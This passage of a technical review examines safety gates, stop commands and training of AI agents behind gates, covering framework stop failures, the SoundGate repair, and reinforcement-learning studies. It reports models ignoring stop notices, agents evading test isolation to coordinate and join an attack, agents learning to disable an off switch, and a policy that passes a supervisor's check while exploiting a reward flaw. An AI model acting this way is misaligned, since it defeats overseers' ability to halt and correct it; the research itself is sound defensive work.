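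Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe drives and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead. A check takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warnings would come too late. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

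ProbGuard guarantees that, with enough recorded runs, its forecast is within a chosen margin of the true probability, at a chosen level of confidence. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 185 to 1,016 runs for the property they check at run time. A stronger guarantee for the household tasks requires 530 to about 100,000 runs. They recorded only 30 runs per task or driving scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results above.

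Even with enough data, the true chance could be 80% when the forecast is 90%. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen states include everything that affects the future. If the agent behaves differently after a refusal and no state records the refusal, more runs won't correct the forecast. The guarantee doesn't limit the harm that remains after an intervention, either.

### How well Markov chains fit real agents

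*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that fits an absorbing chain to recorded runs and checks whether the fit is good enough to use. One check compares the predicted and actual times to success. Another tests whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one.

The second check, for memory, was needed because a chain can predict finishing times well and still be wrong about how the agent behaves. In all 15 sets of artificial runs where the next state depended on the last two states, the simple chain passed the timing check but failed the memory check.

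TraceToChain also predicted success over time to within 5.3 percentage points on runs not used to fit it. But those runs came from artificial Markov chains, so they show that the program can recover a chain when there is one. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove real agents behave like Markov chains, and leaves tests on recorded runs from τ-bench and a coding benchmark for later.

Evidence from real language models is mixed on whether behaviour depends only on the previous step. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined whether a behaviour in a conversation persists from one turn to the next. The last turn had the most influence, but turns two and three steps back still mattered. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) found that a chain with one step of memory was the better description for most runs of reasoning models. It studied hidden patterns in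 the models' reasoning, which may not carry over to tool calls.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as the task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing tasks of different lengths can't settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. In the 1,000 runs with concentrated risk, for example, if each run halts at its first caught attempt, only about 11 of the 100 risky runs remain after ten steps, even if none finishes its task. The average attempt probability among all remaining runs falls from 2% to about 0.2%, although no agent has become safer. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations, so a developer should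 collect them before relaxing a gate for the later steps of a run.

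## Whether a stop command stops the effects

Halting keeps the chance of harm below the gate's miss rate only if nothing takes effect after the halt. If a harmful action went through after one halt in ten, the share of harmed runs in the earlier example would rise from 2.5% to about 7.3%, which is more than the 4.8% harmed when runs continue after a block.

A stop can fail because the agent keeps proposing actions, or because an action that has already started goes on to finish.

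### Asking the agent or ending its loop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether agents obey a command to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were checking a server's health and, after their first or second command, received a notice to stop immediately. Neither model stopped in any of 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining task.

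In half of these runs, the notice was part of a command's output, and the models never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the models mentioned it every time, but only after finishing the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 16 of 20 runs, even though the notice was in the command output.

Munirathinam then used a simulated task to compare asking the agent to stop with forcing it to stop. In half the runs, the harness searched every tool result for a stop notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one.

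| Six models, 20 runs each | Runs that stopped | Actions after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 28 of 120 (23%) | 195 |
| The harness ends the loop | 120 of 120 | 0 |

The second row is true by design, because the model gets no further turn once the loop has ended. The test shows only that the software worked with all six models and ended none of the 60 runs without a notice.

The stop rate in the first row depends heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for 20 of the 28 stops, and the other five models stopped in only 8 of 100 runs. Most of the models were old by 2026 standards, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, so 23% is a poor estimate of the rate for current models. In the server test, the remaining commands only read information, and a model that finishes a harmless check might still stop before a dangerous action.

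An agent can also be right to ignore a stop notice in a tool's output, since attackers plant instructions there. If the harness halts on such text, anyone who can write it can stop the agent. Sending the operator's stop command to the harness through a separate, authenticated channel would be safer.

### Four requirements for a working stop

Ending the loop prevents new proposals but doesn't cancel a payment request that a tool is already sending. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a harness that passed a test that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but failed the wider check that a stop holds everywhere.

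*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), another single-author preprint, sets out what an operator would expect from a stop command. A gated action here is one the operator wants the stop to hold back.

1. While a run is paused for approval, no gated action executes.
2. An action that a person has rejected never executes.
3. Pausing and resuming a run does not make any action execute twice.
4. Once the caller sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, no further action from that run takes effect.

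An action counts as executed when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it submits an email for delivery. A tool may therefore keep computing after a cancellation without breaking the fourth requirement, as long as nothing reaches the outside world.

Khan infers these requirements from the names and documentation of the stop functions, and the frameworks do not formally guarantee them. The four requirements also don't cover whether approved actions go ahead. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that Google's Agent Development Kit could lose an approved action when it combined the replies to parallel approval requests, which would be a serious fault for the customer but would not violate any of the requirements.

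### Four ways a stop can fail

Khan tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. The tests used ordinary functions instead of a language model to carry out the agent's steps, so the results do not depend on what a model proposes. The functions wrote to a log at the moment an action took effect, and Khan decided in advance which log entries would count as a failure.

**While one action is paused for approval, an action running in parallel still completes.** For example, a developer might require a staff member to approve refunds and expect the pause to hold back the confirmation email too.

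1. The agent proposes a $300 refund and the email in the same turn.
2. The framework starts both. The refund's branch pauses for approval.
3. The email goes out.
4. The staff member rejects the refund, but the customer has already read that it is coming.

A faster rejection wouldn't help. In Khan's tests, the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to anyone who could reject it.

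The workflow's structure determines which actions execute during the pause. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, one of the frameworks. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request executed during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed after the approval did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. A developer can therefore avoid this failure in LangGraph by placing every consequential action after the approval.

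**An action repeats on resume.** Some frameworks restart a paused step from its beginning.

1. A step pays a $200 refund.
2. The same step asks a staff member to approve store credit, and the run pauses.
3. The staff member approves.
4. The framework restarts the step and pays the $200 again.

The shop's $500 limit doesn't block this, because the total is only $400. The frameworks that avoid the problem save the completed work and reuse it when the run resumes.

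**An action takes effect after cancellation.** Here the payment tool runs on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the program.

1. The tool starts sending a refund, which takes two seconds.
2. After one second, a staff member cancels the run.
3. The framework reports that the run is cancelled.
4. A second later, the refund goes through.

Cancellation in such systems is often cooperative, meaning it works only if the tool responds to the signal. The *Agentao* (2026) runtime, for example, passes cancellation signals to the tools that support them. In Khan's tests, several frameworks cancelled a tool cleanly when it could be interrupted while waiting, but failed when the same tool ran on a worker thread.

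**An action takes effect after a timeout.** The developer gives the payment tool five seconds, and the payment service is slow.

1. The tool sends the refund request.
2. After five seconds, the framework reports a timeout.
3. After seven seconds, the refund goes through.

If someone sees the timeout and sends the refund again, the shop may pay twice.

The table shows which failures Khan reproduced in each framework.

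| Framework | Parallel action during pause | Repeat on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
| CrewAI | not applicable | not tested | yes | no, but see below |

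All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action let a parallel action run. CrewAI asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. It reports a timeout only after the late action has taken effect, which meets the wording of the fourth requirement but doesn't stop the action. The OpenAI toolkit does not put its own timeout on a tool that it could not interrupt, which at least avoids falsely implying that the timeout would stop the tool.

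These results apply to particular versions, and later updates may fix the leaks. LangGraph and LangGraph.js share a design, so the five leaking frameworks represent four independent designs.

### How often models trigger the leak

A parallel action can escape only if the agent or the workflow starts several actions at once. Khan measured how often models propose a consequential action together with a harmless look-up, using ten tasks written for the purpose and 100 runs per task. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and a DeepSeek model in none. The rates varied greatly between tasks, with GPT-4o reaching 75% on one.

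Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and tested them on three of the tasks that most often trigger the pattern. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with a leak (of 300) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

A leak followed every time a model proposed the parallel calls, because the test used a fixed workflow with the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other. The model-free tests had already shown that LangGraph leaks in that arrangement. In the models' own plans, the calls beside the consequential action were only look-ups, which would do no harm during a pause. The 215 leaks therefore measure how often these models make parallel calls on selected tasks, not how often a deployed agent would cause harm.

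On ordinary benchmark tasks, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns in which the models called tools on τ-bench. Of these, 71 included a consequential action, and none of those included a look-up. GPT-4o proposed two changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action, and Claude never did.

Some tasks lead agents to propose several changes at once. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each required two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it proposed both at once in all 500 runs. About 39% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 30% of its airline tasks need at least two changes, so such jobs aren't unusual.

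Khan also collected 13 public reports of related faults from the frameworks' users. They include repeated actions and cancelled runs that kept going, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. The parallel leak is therefore well demonstrated, but how often it happens in real use is unknown.

### A gate at the moment of effect

Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel has three options. It can make every consequential action wait until all approvals in the step are settled, which sacrifices some parallelism. It can accept the leak. Or it can check each action just before it takes effect, using a component that the step's schedule does not control.

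SoundGate, Khan's repair, takes the last option. It is a small program outside the framework. Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these checks in order:

1. If the run has been cancelled, refuse.
2. If the same action in the same run has already been released, refuse it as a duplicate.
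3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. The first check blocks a worker thread that survives a cancellation, and the second blocks a step that restarts after a pause. In the refund example, the confirmation email waits if the developer has marked it as needing approval. An unmarked email still goes out during the pause, because SoundGate holds individual actions rather than whole runs.

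With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had reproduced in the six frameworks. In a separate trial of 20 retail episodes with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent proposed, with no sign of false blocks in this small sample, and added about a millisecond to each change.

Switching to a different kind of workflow engine would solve only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which keeps a durable record of completed steps. Temporal did not repeat actions on resume, but parallel actions still took effect during a pause, and some actions took effect after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal's documentation includes no guarantee against these effects. SoundGate held back the parallel action on Temporal too.

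### What Khan verified and what remains an assumption

Khan checked the part of SoundGate that makes the decisions with a mathematical proof, which covers a model of the gate with any number of runs and actions. An exhaustive search of smaller versions of the model, the largest with about 75 million states, found no order of events that breaks the rules. Khan also compared the real program with the model over 12 million random operations and found no differences. A separate tool checked how the program handles a few operations that arrive at the same time.

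This work exposed two bugs, which Khan fixed. The first could release the same action twice, and the second could record an action as both released and rejected. But the proof covers a model of the program, and only testing links that model to the program itself.

The guarantee also assumes complete mediation, so it doesn't cover a tool that a developer forgets to connect to SoundGate. Khan's answer is to have the operating system block the tools' network connections to everything except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails instead of acting. Files and other local channels need separate restrictions.

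SoundGate's protection against duplicates depends on the keys. If a restarted step creates a new key for the same $200 refund, SoundGate treats it as a new action and releases it. If two different refunds share a key, it refuses the second. If the tool crashes after SoundGate releases a refund but before sending the payment, the refund remains unpaid. SoundGate treats a retry with the same key as a duplicate and refuses it, so someone has to check whether the customer was paid.

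SoundGate also cannot recall an action it has already released. If it releases a refund just before a staff member cancels the run, the payment may still go through. To meet the fourth requirement strictly, the system would have to wait for released actions to finish before reporting that the run has stopped, or check for a cancellation at the point of payment.

The gate in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the second approach. It rechecks each action just before passing it to a device, and uses a lock so that a stop command cannot arrive between that check and the gate's record of the action.

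### When other agents carry on

Stopping one run may not stop its effects on others. Zhan and colleagues tested a smart-home system in which one agent supplied a corrupted schedule and an assistant used it to control a lamp. If the alarm came after the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13 faulty lamp commands that followed. Cancelling queued commands would not have helped much either, because across their tests only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions had already been issued when the alarm came.

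Stopping all the agents prevented the lamp commands but also shut down the assistant. Airlock instead records which agents have read which data, so it can find everything the bad schedule has reached. In its most selective setting, it withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. The assistant kept answering users, but many of its answers still relied on the bad schedule.

New runs can also resume what a stopped run was doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used shared credentials for a software repository to exchange messages during tests that were supposed to isolate them. Zhan and colleagues recount that OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days new agents had built another message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

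SoundGate's cancellation rule would not cover this case by itself, because it applies to one run and a new agent starts a new run. An operator who wants the activity to end also has to withdraw the permissions that new agents would receive and find out why the agents started the activity.

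## Whether training behind a gate removes the attempts

Blocking and halting do not change the model, so each new run starts with the same tendency to attempt invalid actions. Reinforcement learning can change that tendency because it makes rewarded actions more likely. If a gate runs during training, the agent may learn to stop proposing actions the gate refuses, depending on how the training treats refused proposals.

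### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the refund agent proposes $700, and a shield changes the amount to $500 before the payment. The case is resolved, and the agent earns a reward of 1. The training software then has to assign that reward to either the $700 refund the agent proposed or the $500 refund the shop paid.

In the design by Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner finds out which action the shield executed and always updates its estimate of that action. They discuss two ways to treat the action the learner originally proposed. The learner can assign it a punishment, and so learn that $700 is a bad choice without the shop ever paying it. Or the learner can assign it the same reward as the executed action, which leaves the learner no reason to avoid $700, because the shield always replaces it with a safe action. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training either way,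 since even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy won't choose unsafe actions.

The software can also leave the proposal out of the update.

| Treatment of the $700 proposal | Result for the learner |
|---|---|
| Same reward as the $500 refund | $700 looks as good as $500 |
| Punishment | $700 looks worse than $500 |
| No update | the initial estimate of $700 stays as it was |

With no update, an invalid action can look attractive simply because the learner has never experienced its bad consequences.

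Masking during training has a similar effect. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) mask every action their shield blocks. The score of a blocked action then has no influence on what the agent does, so training does not directly change that score. If someone later removes the mask, the agent can take the action again.

If a gate rejects the agent's proposal instead of replacing it, the agent has to propose something else. If the developer rewards only the final result, a run that ends with a correct $500 refund gets the same reward whether or not the agent first proposed $700, so training rewards the rejected proposal along with the correct one.

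### When a refusal costs nothing

Suppose the agent can propose a refund of only $500 or $700, and it proposes $700 with attempt probability p. If it proposes $700, the gate refuses, and the agent then proposes $500. Every run ends with the correct refund and a reward of 1.

Many training methods for language models follow the policy gradient, which is the rate at which the average reward changes when one of the model's scores changes. As in the softmax formula, let z_a be the score of action a and π(a) its probability. Let Q(a) be the average reward after the agent proposes a, including the effect of anything the gate does. The average reward over all proposals is

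V = Σ π(b)Q(b), summed over all actions b.

The gradient for the score z_a follows in three steps.

1. Raising z_a increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and decreases the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b).
2. Multiplying each change by the reward for that action and adding them up gives π(a)(1 − π(a))Q(a) − Σ π(a)π(b)Q(b), where the sum leaves out a.
3. Every term contains π(a). Taking it out leaves π(a) times Q(a) − Σ π(b)Q(b), where the sum now includes a.

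The result is

change in V per unit of z_a = π(a)(Q(a) − V).

Training therefore raises the score of an action that does better than average and lowers the score of one that does worse. In the example, both proposals lead to a reward of 1, so Q(a) − V is zero for both. Training therefore does not push p down, even if the agent starts by proposing $700 nine times out of ten.

A gate that repairs invalid proposals can make attempts more common. For example, the agent's valid proposals might often be slightly wrong and earn 0.8 on average, while the gate turns every invalid proposal into the correct refund, which earns 1. An attempt then earns more than the average reward, so training raises p.

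In practice, refusals often hurt the agent's performance. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents that did not recover from a blocked action completed far fewer tasks. Rewarding success alone might therefore reduce invalid attempts on tasks where the agent struggles to recover from a refusal, but it would do little where the agent recovers easily.

### Why a penalty never brings p to zero

Now suppose each refused proposal costs the agent a penalty c. Then Q is 1 for the $500 proposal and 1 − c for the $700 one, and V is 1 − cp. The gradient for the score of the $700 proposal is

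−cp(1 − p).

The minus sign means training lowers the score. But the decrease is proportional to p, so it shrinks as attempts become rare. The same change in score also changes p less when p is small, so near zero each update reduces p by an amount proportional to p².

The table shows how many updates this takes with a penalty of 1 and a step size of 0.1, so each update changes a score by a tenth of its gradient.

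| p at the start | p at the end | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | about 250 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | about 2,300 |
| 0.002 | 0.0002 | about 22,500 |

Each tenfold reduction in p, the probability that the policy attempts the invalid action, takes roughly ten times as long as the one before. The action's score remains finite after any finite number of updates, so p stays above zero.

These numbers assume that training uses the exact gradient. In practice, the software estimates the gradient from sampled runs, and a penalty has no effect on runs without an attempt. If one run in 1,000 contains an attempt, a batch of 16 runs contains at least one attempt only 1.6% of the time. A language model also shares its parameters across all contexts, so what it learns on one task can carry over to another, or training on something else can partly undo it. These effects would change the exact numbers.

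A larger penalty speeds up learning, but it can also teach the agent to do nothing. Shperberg and colleagues tested agents that had to cross a grid where some squares could contain lava. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000. Without a shield, an agent trained with a common policy-gradient method mostly learned to stay where it was. An agent whose past mistakes went into a table of blocked actions learned to reach the goal and never repeated a mistake. However, the table prevented the repeats, and Shperberg and colleagues did not test that agent with the table removed.

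### Snake with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested agents after removing the shield. The agents played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. Before the snake reached each junction, the shield calculated the risk of a collision within the next 15 moves for every corridor the snake could enter, assuming the snake played as safely as possible afterwards. It blocked corridors whose risk exceeded a set limit.

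The agents trained in four ways: without a shield, with a shield that had a 1% risk limit, and with shields that had a 1% or 50% limit and also deducted 100 points for each blocked corridor, the same penalty as for losing a game. All the agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action and the agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

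During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. Könighofer and colleagues then had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield. The table gives the results for agents whose rewards encouraged them to cut off their opponent.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
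| Shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Shield, 1% limit, penalty | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Shield, 50% limit, penalty | 741 | 925 | 184 |

All four agents did about equally well with the shield on, but the agent that had trained without it won the most games when it was off. No agent lost through a collision while the shield was on, so the last column roughly shows how many games each agent lost to collisions without it. Könighofer and colleagues report the number of violations only as curves, which also show fewer violations for the agent that trained without a shield.

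The penalties narrowed the gap but did not close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early to be fully effective, because it applied to choosing a corridor that might lead to a collision several moves later, not to the move that caused the crash. The training may also have encouraged risky play. All the shielded agents came to rely on cutting off the other snake, a tactic that requires getting close to it and became dangerous once the shield was removed.

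For a second group of agents, which earned more for apples and nothing for cutting off the opponent, the strict shield with penalties reduced violations considerably, but training without a shield still led to the fewest.

The results appear to come from one trained agent per setting, so the differences among the three shielded agents may be partly due to chance. The unshielded agent learned by crashing repeatedly, which does no harm in a game, but a shop could train an agent this way only with simulated payments.

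### Learners that ignore a gate and learners that adapt to it

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) explain why training methods respond differently to a gate. Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which assumes that the environment executes whatever action the agent chooses. They add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can describe a gate, a human supervisor or a damaged robot arm.

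They then ask what each training method ends up optimizing.

- **Q-learning** updates its estimate for the executed action, using the reward plus the value of the best next action. It doesn't consider whether the supervisor would allow that next action, so it learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, before any intervention. It also ignores the supervisor.
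- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that actually takes effect. It takes future interventions into account, but not an intervention in the current choice.
- **Evolution strategies** try out variations of a policy and keep what raises the total reward. They adapt to every effect of an intervention.

The convergence result for Q-learning requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A perfect gate blocks every $700 refund, so the agent never learns the value of that action from experience. Whether it keeps proposing the refund then depends on its initial estimate of that value and on any penalty it receives when the gate refuses.

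In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent chose between doing a task for real and doing it in a simulation. Either way, it could do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation and aborted the real task if the policy would exploit the flaw there. Doing the real task properly earned 2 points.

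| Method | Chosen task | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | exploits | −3 (aborted) |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | real | works properly | exploits | 3 |

Q-learning and evolution strategies each learned a single policy across all 100 training runs. The Q-learning policy kept attempting something the supervisor always stopped. The evolution strategies policy passed the supervisor's check and still exploited the flaw in the reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable here despite its low score, because its failures make the flaw obvious.

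In another test, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while the other two left it alone. So an agent whose training method ignores a gate may never stop attempting blocked actions, while one whose method adapts to the gate may learn to bypass it rather than follow the rule.

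The policy gradient derived above belongs with the methods that adapt, because Q(a) includes whatever the gate does after a proposal. This matters if the gate sometimes misses a violation. Suppose a violation that gets through earns g more than a valid action, and a refused one costs c. On average, an attempt then earns

mg − (1 − m)c

more than a valid action, where m is the miss probability. With m = 0.05, attempts pay off if the penalty is less than about 5% of the gain. In the earlier example, the gate caught every obvious attempt but missed half of the subtle ones. If the penalty is half the gain, obvious attempts lose c each time, while subtle ones gain a quarter of g on average. Training would reduce the obvious attempts and increase the subtle ones, so p might fall while m rises.

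These results are about reinforcement learning in general. The agents were small programs that learned simple games from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned a lot about rules before this kind of training begins.

### Training LLM agents on a gate's verdicts

Two 2026 preprints use the checks behind a gate to train language models. Both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several runs of the same task and rewards each relative to the others.

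Elkoussy and Perez, whose gate ended runs after three violations in the tests described earlier, also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward came from the weighted share of rules that a finished run satisfied, a quarter from the correct answer, and a quarter from similarity to a reference solution. The table shows results before and after training.

| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
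|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures, new values | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Procedures left out of training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The model improved on procedures and tool names it had not seen in training, which suggests that it learned more than fixed sequences of calls. But the compliance score doesn't measure the attempt rate, because it also falls when the agent leaves out a required call and doesn't count attempts per step. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 per run, which by itself gives the agent fewer opportunities to break a rule. The reward combined three goals, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the rules. Elkoussy and Perez also trained only one small model.

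Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model behind a live gate. The model's task was to remove line overloads from a simulated power grid. The gate tested each proposed action on a copy of the simulation and blocked any that would overload another line or make an existing overload noticeably worse. After a block, the model could propose a different action.

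Zhou and colleagues deducted between 0.3 and 1 point for every proposal the gate refused. They compared three ways of scoring permitted steps that made progress without fully solving the problem: a fixed reward, the share of overloads removed, and a detailed score that measured how much each overload shrank and subtracted points if one grew. They then tested the models with and without the gate.

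| Training reward | Grid recovered with the gate | Grid recovered without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78% | 78% |
| Detailed score | 96% | 84% |
| Fixed reward | 89% | 73% |
| Share of overloads removed | 89% | 67% |

As in Snake, the trained models did well behind the gate and lost much of their advantage without it. Once the gate was removed, the models trained with two of the three rewards did worse than before training, even though training had penalized every refusal by the gate. This evidence is thin, because each trained percentage seems to cover 45 episodes, so the difference between 84% and 78% is only three episodes. Results on 15 other scenarios are more encouraging, though the sample is still small. Without the gate, the model trained with the detailed score recovered 14 of them, compared with 9 for the original model.

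Zhou and colleagues also show how a reward for passing the gate can encourage useless moves. If every permitted step earns half a point, an agent that makes eight permitted but useless moves collects 4 points, while one that fixes the grid in three steps collects 1.5. Training on that reward would favour an agent that follows the rules without finishing its task.

A model can make an invalid move and still bring the grid back to normal, so the recovery rates don't measure how often the trained model attempts an invalid action with the gate removed. Elkoussy and Perez's compliance scores don't measure this either, so we can't tell from these results how far training lowered p.

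A developer could measure the effect of training by running the same simulated tasks before and after it, with the gate switched off both times. Something other than the gate should label the proposed actions as valid or invalid, because the violations that remain after training may be mainly those the gate misses. By the rule of three, showing that training has reduced the per-step probability of an invalid attempt, p, from 0.02 to below 0.0002 takes about 15,000 independent steps with no invalid attempts.
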